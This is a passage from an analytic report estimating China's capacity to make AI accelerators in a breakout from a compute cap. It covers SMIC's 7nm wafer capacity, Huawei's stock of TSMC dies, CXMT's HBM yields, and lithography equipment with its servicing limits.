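A slow production line also holds more unfinished work. If a wafer takes six months to process, the plant always contains about half a year's worth of partly made dies. At the average rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, that would be enough for about 535,000 Ascend 950s, or 270,000 H100-equivalents. These partly made dies would already be part of the breakout reserve when a cap collapsed.

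### How many wafers SMIC can start

SMIC doesn't report its 7nm-class capacity separately, and outside estimates are far apart.

| Estimate | Wafers per month | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TD Cowen, mid-2025 | About 20,000 | SMIC's 7nm capacity, about 15,000 of it for Huawei |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below |
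| Nikkei's sources, February 2026 | Fewer than 20,000 | China's output at 7nm and 5nm performance levels |
| UBS, early 2026 | 30,000–50,000 | China's capacity at 28nm and below |

Patel and colleagues described their figures as conservative. The Nikkei figure, from TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), is less than half as high. Timing could explain part of the difference, since Nikkei's sources described output and Patel and colleagues estimated capacity. With a six-month process, the wafers leaving SMIC's plants in February 2026 had started the previous August. If SMIC was starting about 20,000 wafers a month in mid-2025 and expanded quickly that autumn, both figures could be correct.

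The UBS estimate is harder to reconcile with the high figure because it also includes older processes. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* infers from it that SMIC's 7nm-capable lines process considerably fewer than 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month.

Several developments have added capacity since then, or should have. SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized by TrendForce (2025). Doubling from 20,000 wafers a month would bring it to about 40,000. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, on government orders. Hua Hong has reportedly begun 7nm production and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Plants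 linked to Huawei would add more. Nikkei's sources gave a national target of 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years.

Demand still exceeds supply. In July, Liang and Li (2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*) described SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. In November, SMIC said it expected the AI chip supply chain to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). The company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*) and 97.3% in the third (24 Orë, 2026, *SMIC rrit fitimin e tremujorit të tretë me 123.4%*).

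Those percentages are weak evidence about the 7nm lines, however, because SMIC mostly makes older kinds of chips. Its total capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.06 million 8-inch wafers a month, according to TrendForce. An advanced wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch wafer, so 20,000 advanced wafers a month would be about 4% of the total, and 45,000 would be about 10%.

Working backward from chip output gives another check on the capacity estimates. At the yields in the table above, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would need about 4,400 wafers a month. The 430,000 Ascend 910Cs would need another 6,300 if SMIC made all their dies. Fifty million Huawei phone processors a year, a round number for illustration, would need 13,000. Cambricon hopes to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, though low yields at SMIC may prevent it, according to Tom's Hardware's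 *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Those accelerators might add a few thousand wafers a month. The total is between 20,000 and 30,000 wafers a month, much closer to the lower capacity estimates than to 60,000.

This test depends on yield. If real yields were half those in the table, making the same number of chips would take 40,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, and the figures from Patel and colleagues would look about right. High capacity with poor yields would produce as many chips as low capacity with good yields. Most of the evidence fits a SMIC capacity of 25,000 to 45,000 wafers a month in late 2026, but 60,000 is possible.

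Forecasts of die production differ even more than those of capacity. JP Morgan expected Chinese plants to supply Huawei with 600,000 to 650,000 large dies in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026, according to 3DTested. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make nearly 2.5 million in 2025. JP Morgan's 2026 forecast is equivalent by area to about 1.4 million 950-size dies, roughly half the number that Epoch AI's estimate for the 950 requires. If JP Morgan is right, the supply of logic dies as well as memory could keep Huawei well below 1.5 million chips in 2026.

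Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck for Ascend production by the end of 2025. This is compatible with the shortage Liang and Li describe, because the two claims concern different customers. On the arithmetic above, Ascends use about half of even a 20,000-wafer capacity, so Huawei could have enough logic dies for its limited memory supply while smaller designers wait for theirs. In a breakout, the government could decree which designers get the capacity.

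### The dies Huawei obtained from TSMC

Huawei built many of its earlier Ascends with dies made by TSMC rather than SMIC. Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from supplying Huawei without a license. According to Epoch AI, Huawei evaded those rules in 2024 by buying about $500 million of 7nm wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. Government sources told the think tank CSIS that the number was more than 2 million, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

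The stock gave Huawei time while SMIC improved. At the 18% yield in the table, SMIC would need about 200,000 wafers, or ten months of production at 20,000 wafers a month, to make 2.9 million dies of this size. At a 40% yield it would still need about 90,000 wafers.

Huawei has probably used most of these dies. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected them to run out within nine months, and Epoch AI assumes Huawei will use them up during 2026. Nobody outside Huawei appears to have counted what is left, but the shipment estimates allow a rough calculation. If most Ascends shipped in 2024 were 910Bs and 80% of packages survived assembly, the shipments that Patel and colleagues report for 2024 and 2025 used about 2.5 million dies. The 430,000 Ascend 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would use another 1.1 million. The total of 3.6 million is about 700,000 more than TSMC supplied, so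 SMIC must have made some of them.

The number of dies left over therefore depends on how many SMIC made. Using JP Morgan's figure for 2025, Huawei would end 2026 with almost no spare dies of this type. Using the figure from Patel and colleagues, it would have nearly 2 million, some from each manufacturer. Those could make about 760,000 working 910Cs, or 600,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than two thirds of Huawei's estimated 2026 output. However, Huawei would need more than 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to finish them.

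China may still be able to get some logic dies from TSMC. Chinese AI chip designers that can still order from TSMC are now limited to simpler chips on an older, 16nm-class process, according to 3DTested. But in 2025 Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still using shell companies to get its networking chips and server processors made at TSMC. Each wafer TSMC supplies for those products frees capacity at SMIC for Ascend chips, and inspectors who monitored only Chinese plants would miss those wafers.

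## High-bandwidth memory as the tightest constraint

Huawei probably has enough logic dies for the chips it can finish, but it is short of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them. Epoch AI assumes in its forecasts that HBM will limit Ascend production through 2028. Huawei has relied mostly on foreign HBM, and Chinese manufacturers are only now starting to make a replacement. Prices reflect the shortage. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

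### How a memory stack is built

HBM starts as DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. A plant prints the memory circuits on a wafer, etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. The copper forms vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, that carry data and power between the layers of the finished stack.

The plant then glues the wafer to a rigid carrier, grinds its back until it is about 50 micrometers thick, and cuts it into dies. It stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. Tiny solder bumps join each layer to the one below. Chen and Li report in *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* that CXMT planned to bond its stacks by the same method as SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. In this method, the manufacturer melts the solder in all the layers at once, then fills the gaps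 with a liquid compound that hardens.

Each stage spoils some of the output of the one before, so the losses multiply:

Y = w × sⁿ

Here Y is the share of printed memory dies that end up in a working stack, w is the share that work before stacking, s is the chance that adding one layer succeeds, and n is the number of layers. Suppose 80% of dies work and each layer succeeds 95% of the time. With eight layers, 66% of stacks work and 53% of the printed dies end up in one. With twelve layers, the figures drop to 54% and 43%.

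The formula assumes that the manufacturer tests the dies and stacks only good ones. Without that test, only 17% of eight-layer stacks would work, even with perfect bonding, because one bad die can ruin the other seven. Packaging adds further losses, since an Ascend 910C that fails at that stage can waste eight good stacks and two good logic dies.

### CXMT's first HBM3E

HBM3E is the fifth generation of HBM, and the South Korean and American manufacturers have moved on to the sixth, HBM4. CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities by the end of August 2026, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this as risk production, an early stage when a manufacturer runs wafers before fully proving the process.

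Two people familiar with CXMT's plans gave Reuters the first yield figures in late October. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. In early December, Morgan Stanley estimated the yield at about 40% and said mass production had started in November, while Nomura estimated about 25% after final testing, according to 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*.

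Reuters gives only an overall yield, not separate yields for wafers and stacking. An overall yield of 25% could mean that 80% of CXMT's memory dies and 31% of its stacks work, or that 36% of dies and 70% of stacks do. Both cases use the same number of wafers for each good stack, but the first requires assembling more than three stacks to get one that works, so it needs over twice as much bonding equipment as the second.

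CXMT's HBM yield problems may start at the wafer stage. *HBM 기술 개발 현황과 기업 History* (2026), a Korean brokerage report, predicts that CXMT's wafer yields for HBM will be well below the industry norm because HBM dies are larger than ordinary memory dies and must meet stricter requirements. CXMT has also sent customers a revised HBM3E with changes meant to improve yields, but Reuters' sources did not say which production stage the changes affect.

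A low yield at this point isn't unusual. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly had yields of only 10% to 20% when they began mass production of HBM3E in 2024, and 장 cites expectations in the Chinese industry that CXMT will reach 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. CXMT has improved quickly before. According to TrendForce, its yield on DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers, rose from 50% to 80%. But DDR5 doesn't require a stack of eight working dies, so that improvement is only a rough guide to what CXMT can achieve with HBM.

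If a wafer holds 500 HBM dies, a round number for illustration, then at a 25% yield it provides about 16 eight-layer stacks, enough for four Ascend 950DTs. By the previous section's estimate, one logic wafer supplies dies for 25 Ascend 950 packages, so equipping them all with HBM would take more than six memory wafers. It would take four at a 40% yield, and a little over two at SK Hynix's 70%.

Speed may also be a problem. One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in testing. The 950DT is rated at 4 terabytes per second across four stacks, so each stack has to deliver 1 terabyte per second. HBM3E can reach about 1.2, but standard HBM3 reaches only about 0.8. With stacks at that speed, a 950DT would get about 3.3 terabytes per second, a modest loss that a government in a breakout would surely accept.

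### The foreign stockpile

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before that December's US export controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei and subtracts the stacks used in the chips Huawei built from late 2024 through 2025, allowing for a 20% loss in packaging.

| Step in the estimate | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Total stockpile | 13.0 million |
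| Huawei's share | 10.4 million |
| Used in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, at four stacks each | 1.5 million |
| Used in 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, at eight stacks each | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remainder would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000, assuming that Huawei used smuggled HBM in some of its 2025 chips and so saved part of the stockpile. This brings its estimate for 2026 to 430,000 910Cs.

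Epoch AI assumes in its model that Huawei will keep building 910Cs until its stockpiled memory runs out in 2026, which makes commercial sense when customers want more chips than Huawei can supply. How much memory was left at the start of 2026 depends heavily on the packaging yield. If 90% of packages had worked instead of 80%, Huawei would have started the year with enough stockpiled memory for about 410,000 910Cs. At 70%, it would have had enough for only 150,000.

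The other 20% of the stockpile, 2.6 million stacks, presumably went to other Chinese designers. If they used none of it, which is unlikely, it would be enough for 260,000 working 910Cs, or about 210,000 H100-equivalents. But a government that expected a cap to fail would have good reason to buy and store memory early, and inspectors who counted only finished chips would miss the stored memory.

Some HBM smuggling continues. Epoch AI estimates its volume by converting the excess revenue of the two suspected distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, into memory at $15 per gigabyte. For 2026, this gives Huawei about $144 million worth of memory, enough for 80,000 950DTs. Reuters' sources said that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would cover only about 27,000 chips. However, the estimate excludes any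 memory that reaches China by other routes.

Even the higher figure adds only about 3,300 H100-equivalents a month. Smuggled memory would matter more in a breakout if China had built up a large stockpile beforehand.

### What Chinese memory allows through 2030

As foreign supplies run down, most forecasts of Chinese AI chip production depend on how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM. The most detailed figures come from SemiAnalysis's *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026).

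| End of year | All CXMT wafer starts per month | For HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

CXMT could in principle move wafers to HBM faster, but it has little commercial reason to, because a worldwide memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM extremely profitable. CXMT's operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, with almost no revenue from HBM. Wang and colleagues already assume that the government will push CXMT to make more HBM than it would choose to.

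To estimate Ascend production, Epoch AI treats these figures as rates reached at the end of each year and adds its five-month cycle time. These two assumptions alone cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters. Epoch AI then adjusts for yields and for Huawei's share of CXMT's memory (65% by 2028). It estimates that Chinese HBM would support just under 1 million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips in 2028, compared with about 120,000 in 2026.

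The table below changes one assumption at a time, starting from a round 1 million. It assumes that CXMT's capacity grows steadily between the year-end figures and that logic dies remain plentiful.

| Change | H100-equivalents in 2028 |
|---|---|
| HBM yields are half of what Epoch AI assumes | 0.5 million |
| CXMT's whole HBM expansion runs six months late | 0.75 million |
| All Chinese HBM counts, not only Huawei's share | 1.5 million |
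| Each gigabyte of memory supports twice as much computing power | 2 million |

Yield and the amount of memory in each chip have the largest effects. Huawei could use less memory per chip by putting shorter stacks beside the same logic dies. Such chips would be worse at running large models, and Epoch AI notes that they would need more logic from SMIC for each gigabyte of memory. Huawei's share of the memory would matter less in a breakout, since the government could direct all of it to one designer.

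Recent reports suggest that the expansion is already late. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate includes 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, which need 1.2 million stacks, allowing for packaging losses. At 16 stacks per wafer, that is about 75,000 wafers, and with a five-month lag CXMT would have had to start nearly all of them before August. But in August CXMT was making only small quantities, and in late October it was still preparing for limited production. A new 17.1 billion yuan (about $2.4 billion) HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has also been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of the year, according to 장. If the 240,000 chips depend on CXMT's HBM3E, most of them will therefore probably appear in 2027.

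Digital Today cites reports that CXMT planned to process 60,000 HBM wafers a month in 2026, twice the SemiAnalysis figure. That plan may be out of date, because the reports concerned HBM3 and, according to the Korean brokerage report, CXMT probably skipped that generation to work on HBM3E. More wafers also may not mean more good stacks, since 60,000 wafers at a 25% yield produce only as many as 30,000 at 50%.

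Epoch AI's projection for 2030 is much rougher. It assumes that by the end of that year China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, about 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications. Epoch AI guesses that the chip will have 384 gigabytes of HBM and eight times the arithmetic speed of the 950, which would make it worth about four H100s. On these assumptions, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

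Several of these assumptions are generous. Some analysts expect 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month rather than 2 million, which would reduce the result to roughly 8 to 13 million. The guess about the 980 also implies twice as much computing power per gigabyte as the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT. If that ratio didn't improve, the original range would fall by half, to between 6 and 9 million.

Logic dies could become the limit before then. Making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year would take 100,000 to 150,000 logic wafers a month, at the 10 per wafer estimated earlier for the Ascend 950. China's reported national target for advanced logic is 100,000 wafers a month, which also has to cover phone chips and other products. Better yields would reduce the number of wafers needed, but memory may no longer be the tightest constraint by 2030.

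### XMC and the other memory makers

Besides CXMT, China could also get HBM from XMC, a smaller manufacturer in Wuhan. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. On that assumption, XMC would provide about 12% of Huawei's Chinese-made HBM in 2026, enough for roughly 28,000 950DT chips.

The Korean brokerage report casts doubt on this because it describes CXMT as the only Chinese DRAM maker aiming to mass-produce HBM3 or newer memory. The 950DT needs memory of at least that class. If XMC makes an older generation, its stacks might still suit the 910C, and Huawei could use them to finish any spare 910C dies.

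Digital Today also reports that YMTC, a leading maker of flash storage, and JCET, a packaging company, are helping to build a domestic HBM supply chain. YMTC's flash products already use hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly without solder. That experience could help it make HBM, though it would still need a source of DRAM dies. Epoch AI expects two other memory makers, JHICC and SwaySure, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. None of these companies is likely to add much to the supply in the next year or two.

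### Building chips without HBM

Huawei has already worked around the shortage with the Ascend 950PR. Epoch AI believes the chip's memory is similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

CXMT is much better at making low-power DRAM than high-bandwidth memory. Its LPDDR5X matches the data rate of mainstream flagship products from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). Kim's *CXMT Puts the Spotlight on 'Low-Power DRAM,' an HBM Alternative* (2026) reported in August that CXMT would begin mass-producing the next generation, LPDDR6, in the second half of the year.

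The 950PR's drawback is that it has less memory bandwidth than the 950DT. To reach the 950's rated 8-bit speed, it has to perform 625 operations for every byte it reads from memory, while the 950DT needs only 250.

Text generation falls far short of either number. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and performs about two operations with each. If a model has 80 gigabytes of weights and uses all of them for every token, a 950PR can generate at most 20 tokens per second for one user, and a 950DT can generate 50. A chip can serve many users at once and reuse each weight for all of them, but a 950PR would have to process more than 300 tokens together to reach full speed, compared with 125 for a 950DT. The chip must also keep rereading separate stored data for each user's conversation.

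Reading a prompt is different because the chip can process thousands of tokens together. It uses each weight many times after loading it, so arithmetic speed matters more than bandwidth.

Training on existing text also processes many tokens together, so the 950PR should be usable for it even though Huawei aims the 950DT at that market. The 950PR has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, about half its bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, and more memory (128 gigabytes against 80). The two chips therefore need a similar number of operations per byte to stay busy, about 625 for the 950PR and 590 for the H100. Developers have trained many leading models on H100s, so low bandwidth alone is not a good reason to leave 950PRs out of a count of training chips.

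Some parts of training depend on memory bandwidth, such as updating the weights after each step. Suppose a 950DT spends 20% of its time on work like this. A 950PR would need 2.5 times as long for that part and the same time for the rest, so the run would take 30% longer. Networking and software could slow the run further, as with any Ascend chip.

Reinforcement learning is harder to do on 950PRs. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. The 950PR is well suited to the learning step, but generating the attempts is the kind of work it does worst. A state with a mixed stock of chips could generate the attempts on its Nvidia chips, 910Cs and 950DTs and use 950PRs for the rest, but a state with almost nothing but 950PRs would get much less out of each chip.

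How much memory limits a breakout therefore depends on which chip China builds. If SMIC used 25,000 logic wafers a month, at the low end of the range estimated above, entirely for Ascend 950s, it would supply dies for 625,000 packages a month. To fill them with HBM at a 25% yield, CXMT would need about 160,000 HBM wafers a month, more than five times the number expected at the end of 2026. To fill them with LPDDR instead, it would need about 67,000 ordinary wafers a month, assuming an 80% yield and no more data per wafer than in the HBM example. That is about a fifth of CXMT's total capacity, and most of those wafers would be diverted from phones and computers.

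## Chipmaking equipment bought before the export controls

China needs more chipmaking machines to process more AI wafers, and five foreign companies have supplied most of its advanced machines. ASML makes lithography machines. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States make much of the equipment that coats, etches and inspects wafers. As export controls tightened, Chinese chipmakers bought far more of this equipment.

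News reports use the word "stockpile" for three different things. Most of the machines are probably already running, so in a breakout the government could only move them to other work. Some may still be in crates, and only these could add capacity quickly. Chinese plants also hold spare parts and materials, which determine how long the installed machines would keep working if foreign suppliers cut China off.

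### What China bought

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, used the five companies' own figures. China spent $38 billion with them in 2024, which was 39% of their combined revenue and 66% more than in 2022. That puts the 2022 total at about $23 billion. Both totals include services as well as machines.

A separate figure supports the 2024 total. China spent a record $26 billion on chipmaking equipment in the first seven months of that year, according to Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines* (2024). At that pace, it would have spent about $45 billion over the full year. The committee estimates that the five companies have 80% to 85% of the world market. If their share in China was similar, their $38 billion would imply total spending of $45 billion to $48 billion.

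ASML's sales to China rose from €7.2 billion in 2023 to €10.2 billion in 2024, or 36% of its 2024 revenue, according to Fudzilla. That leaves roughly $27 billion of the 2024 total for the other four companies. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) puts China's share of 2024 revenue at 41%, probably because it excludes servicing, and reports a drop to 33% in 2025. The share was 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second, according to The Next Web's *ASML shares fell 6.5%*. Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) reported in October that ASML expects about 20% for the whole of 2026. These percentages exaggerate the decline in purchases because demand for AI chips has raised ASML's sales elsewhere.

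For assessing a breakout, the number of machines is more useful than the amount spent. The most detailed count comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a research group, which reported in September 2026 that China has 343 immersion DUV machines, including 270 from ASML that can make 7nm-class chips (Shilov 2026, *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*). Immersion machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines than "dry" DUV machines can.

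HardverFokusz.hu reports that China may have bought as many as 90 DUV machines a year. That is probably a peak, since *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) puts imports at about 180 in total from 2021 to 2024. If China bought at the peak rate through 2025 and the first half of 2026, the total would reach about 315. China also owned some machines before 2021, so a total of 343 is plausible.

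### Which purchases suit 7nm-class lines

China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, so its 7nm-class lines depend on immersion DUV. The best models are ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors, the 2050i and 2100i. SMIC allegedly used the 2000i or newer models for its second 7nm-class process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*. Their main advantage is overlay, which is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with the one beneath it. The 2100i has an overlay of 1.5 nanometers, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography*. Accurate overlay is especially valuable to SMIC because multiple patterning requires many alignments.

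The Dutch government revoked the export licenses for the 2050i and 2100i in September 2024, but Fudzilla reports that many had already shipped and that China's newest lines use them.

The older NXT:1980i is a borderline case. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025) told Congress that immersion machines like it can make both 28nm chips, which China can legally produce with them, and 7nm chips, which US controls are meant to prevent. The Dutch government still allowed some Chinese firms to buy the 1980i to make older kinds of chips. In a breakout, a buyer's promise to make only those chips would do little to stop it from making more advanced ones.

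The other 73 immersion machines in the count are presumably older ASML models or machines from the Japanese company Nikon. They could probably print the simpler layers of a 7nm-class chip. Dry DUV machines can't print the chip's finest patterns, but they are still used to print coarser ones on the same wafers. China bought most of the dry machines that ASML sold in 2023 and 2024.

The purchases from the other four companies are much harder to sort. Etching and coating machines have no equivalent of a lithography machine's wavelength that would limit them to older chips, and the committee's totals don't separate equipment by production line. The committee also found that Lam may have redirected some sales from restricted Chinese companies to newer ones that the US had not yet restricted, so the buyer's name doesn't reliably show where a machine ended up.

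### From machines to wafers

A simple formula converts lithography machines into wafers:

wafers per month = exposures the machine makes per month ÷ exposures each wafer needs

Here, an exposure means one pass of a whole wafer through the machine. ASML rates the NXT:1980Di, a version of the 1980i, at 275 wafers per hour, so it would make 198,000 exposures if it ran nonstop for 30 days. In practice, machines stop for maintenance, test wafers and mask changes, and SMIC doesn't publish how many immersion exposures its processes need. The table therefore assumes values for the time lost to these stops and the number of exposures per wafer.

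| Case | Share of rated speed | Immersion exposures per wafer | Wafers per machine per month | Machines for 25,000–45,000 wafers | Machines for 100,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 80% | 30 | 5,300 | 5–9 | 19 |
| Middle | 60% | 40 | 3,000 | 8–15 | 34 |
| Poor | 40% | 60 | 1,300 | 19–34 | 76 |

The estimate given earlier for SMIC's 7nm-class capacity is 25,000 to 45,000 wafers a month, and China's reported national target is 100,000. Even in the poor case, the 270 suitable machines could expose about 350,000 7nm-class wafers a month, about eight times the top of SMIC's range.

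The arithmetic suggests that China could expand 7nm production by moving immersion machines from other work, though Low and colleagues argue that it can expand only by importing more machines or making its own. Most of the 270 machines are probably making memory or older logic chips, which many were bought to make, and plants have little commercial reason to give them up. Some belong to memory makers, so taking too many would reduce the supply of memory for AI chips.

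The calculation probably overstates what a transfer could achieve, because it treats every machine as interchangeable. If the finest layers need a 2000i or a newer model, the number of those machines sets the limit, and nobody has published a reliable count of them. Such a limit would fit the earlier suggestion that SMIC is short of better DUV machines. A production line also needs etching, coating and inspection equipment to match, and multiple patterning increases the amount needed.

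If everything else were available, one more machine would support 3,000 wafers a month. At about 10 H100-equivalents per wafer, that is roughly 30,000 H100-equivalents a month, about 40% of Huawei's average monthly output in 2026.

### How many machines are still in crates

Reports disagree about whether China has many uninstalled machines. Benchmark.pl's *Chiny wykupiły maszyny na zapas* (2026) reports that Chinese firms put ASML machines in warehouses. According to Gerke, in *China hortet ASML-Technik*, the stockpile would cover several years of expansion. But in *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, puts the number in operation at about 350. If that is right and China has 343 machines in total, there are no spares.

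The two figures are so close that they may come from the same count, with "in operation" used loosely to mean machines in the country. The conversion above is consistent with many machines being idle, but they could be in crates or in plants that use them lightly. Lightly used machines may be the better reserve for a breakout, since they already have power, a clean room and trained staff.

ASML's own engineers normally assemble and calibrate its new scanners, so an uninstalled scanner would be harder to get working after a cutoff than before it. Thirty uninstalled scanners could in theory support 90,000 more wafers a month, but only with the rest of the equipment for those production lines. In 2024 China spent more than twice as much with the other four companies as with ASML, which gives a rough idea of how much other equipment each scanner needs.

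### Running without foreign support

An installed machine still needs regular calibration, consumables, software updates, repairs and help from the manufacturer's engineers, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. Chinese plants could stock up on parts or hire independent engineers, but TrendForce doubts that outsiders could fully replace the precision components and proprietary software.

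Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* describes how Chinese fabs have obtained better wafer stages, optical parts and sensors through secondary channels and used independent engineers to do the upgrades. Engineers who can upgrade these machines can presumably also do many of the simpler repairs.

Past restrictions have not shown whether SMIC can keep its best scanners running without servicing. In 2024 Tom's Hardware warned that the scanners might stop working by 2025 if they were not serviced. van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, reported that the Dutch government planned to let the relevant service licenses lapse at the end of that year. SMIC kept expanding, but Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* noted in July 2025 that ASML and Tokyo Electron were still servicing machines that SMIC used for advanced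 chips.

American equipment provides somewhat better evidence of what happens when a manufacturer withdraws support. By August 2024 the US had already barred its companies from servicing their most advanced machines in China, and SMIC's advanced output has grown since then. This suggests that losing a manufacturer's support does not quickly stop a plant. The same may not be true of ASML's scanners, because Chinese companies make substitutes for much of the American equipment but have nothing comparable to replace a scanner.

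There is no good public measurement of how fast scanners fail without support. The table shows what would happen if plants lost 1% or 5% of their working scanners each month and could not replace them.

| Time after the cutoff | 1% lost per month | 5% lost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 94% still working | 74% |
| 12 months | 89% | 54% |
| 24 months | 79% | 29% |

Output could fall faster than the number of working scanners. A scanner that drifts out of calibration spoils more dies before it stops working, and the other types of equipment a line needs would fail too. If scanners, coating machines and inspection machines were each available only 90% of the time, and every wafer needed all three, output might drop to 70% of its full level in the worst case, where no two types are ever down at the same time.

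A government that cared only about AI chips could slow the decline by taking scanners and parts from other plants. If the 7nm-class lines use 15 scanners and lose 5% of them each month, keeping all 15 running for two years would take about 18 replacements, a small part of the 270. Production of phone, car and memory chips would fall first. The loss of memory chips would eventually hurt AI chip production too, but the government could protect memory lines in the same way.

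Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, would be harder to replace than machine parts. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for the main types of DUV machine, according to Low and colleagues, and Japan is the main foreign source. A plant uses photoresist at every exposure and can't salvage it the way it can take parts from an old machine.

The government could again give AI lines priority. If 7nm-class lines used a tenth of the country's photoresist, a three-month national supply would last them 30 months. But photoresist typically deteriorates within about a year in storage, so the stock would probably go bad before it ran out. Formulas for older chips also may not work on the finest layers.

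If servicing, parts and photoresist all stopped at once, a reasonable guess is that 7nm-class output would stay close to normal for the first six months. After a year, it might be 50% to 90% of its original level, depending mostly on failure rates and how well repairs worked. It could then fall to very little as the last usable photoresist ran out, unless China had found a new source. A cutoff would therefore limit a long breakout much more than one lasting less than a year, which could be nearly over before the cutoff had much effect.

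### Chinese toolmakers

Using Chinese equipment would reduce this dependence, and that equipment has improved quickly outside lithography. The House committee reports that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the authorities were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. According to its sources, officials relaxed the rule for advanced lines when suitable Chinese machines weren't available.

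If plants follow the rule, a foreign ban on servicing equipment would affect a shrinking share of each new production line. The ban could still stop production, because the foreign half will include the machines that are hardest to replace, such as lithography scanners. Even a line with 90% Chinese equipment can't run without a working scanner.

China is far behind in lithography. Its 2015 industrial plan set a target of making immersion DUV machines domestically by 2025 (CSIS, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*), but it missed that target. According to reports in July 2026, a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, was leading an effort to mass-produce them. James (2026), in *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, puts production at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.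 ASML makes about 130 a year (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

A second effort comes from Yuliangsheng, a company with ties to Huawei. SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28nm machine in September 2025. In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) judged in late October that China's new immersion machines were not yet ready for production.

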